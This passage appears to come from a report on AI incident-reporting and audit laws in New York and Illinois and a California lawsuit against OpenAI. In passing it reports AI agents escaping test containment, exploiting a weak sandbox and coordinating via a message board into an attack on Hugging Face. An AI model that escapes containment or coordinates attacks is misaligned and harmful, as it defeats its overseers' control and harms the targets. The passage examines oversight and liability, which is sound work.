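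New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, made the same point to Fortune (2026) and wants legislators to expand the laws. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will therefore make little difference to incidents like those of 2026, because a 72-hour limit applies only to reportable incidents.

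The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require audits. These audits could matter more because an auditor could examine how a developer contains its tests even if no incident had met the definition. But the agents in the Hugging Face case went from a shared message board to a coordinated attack within a week, so a yearly audit would at best have found the weak sandbox beforehand.

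None of these laws would apply to the hiring agent's provider, which builds on another firm's model, but they could apply to that firm if it is large enough.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The allegation concerns what OpenAI did to prevent the attack, so it doesn't depend on whether the model was on sale or the incident was reportable. Gori raises a similar issue about the EU's product liability law, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether an AI company need only say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine the precautions it took. A California court may have to examine OpenAI's precautions before regulators do.
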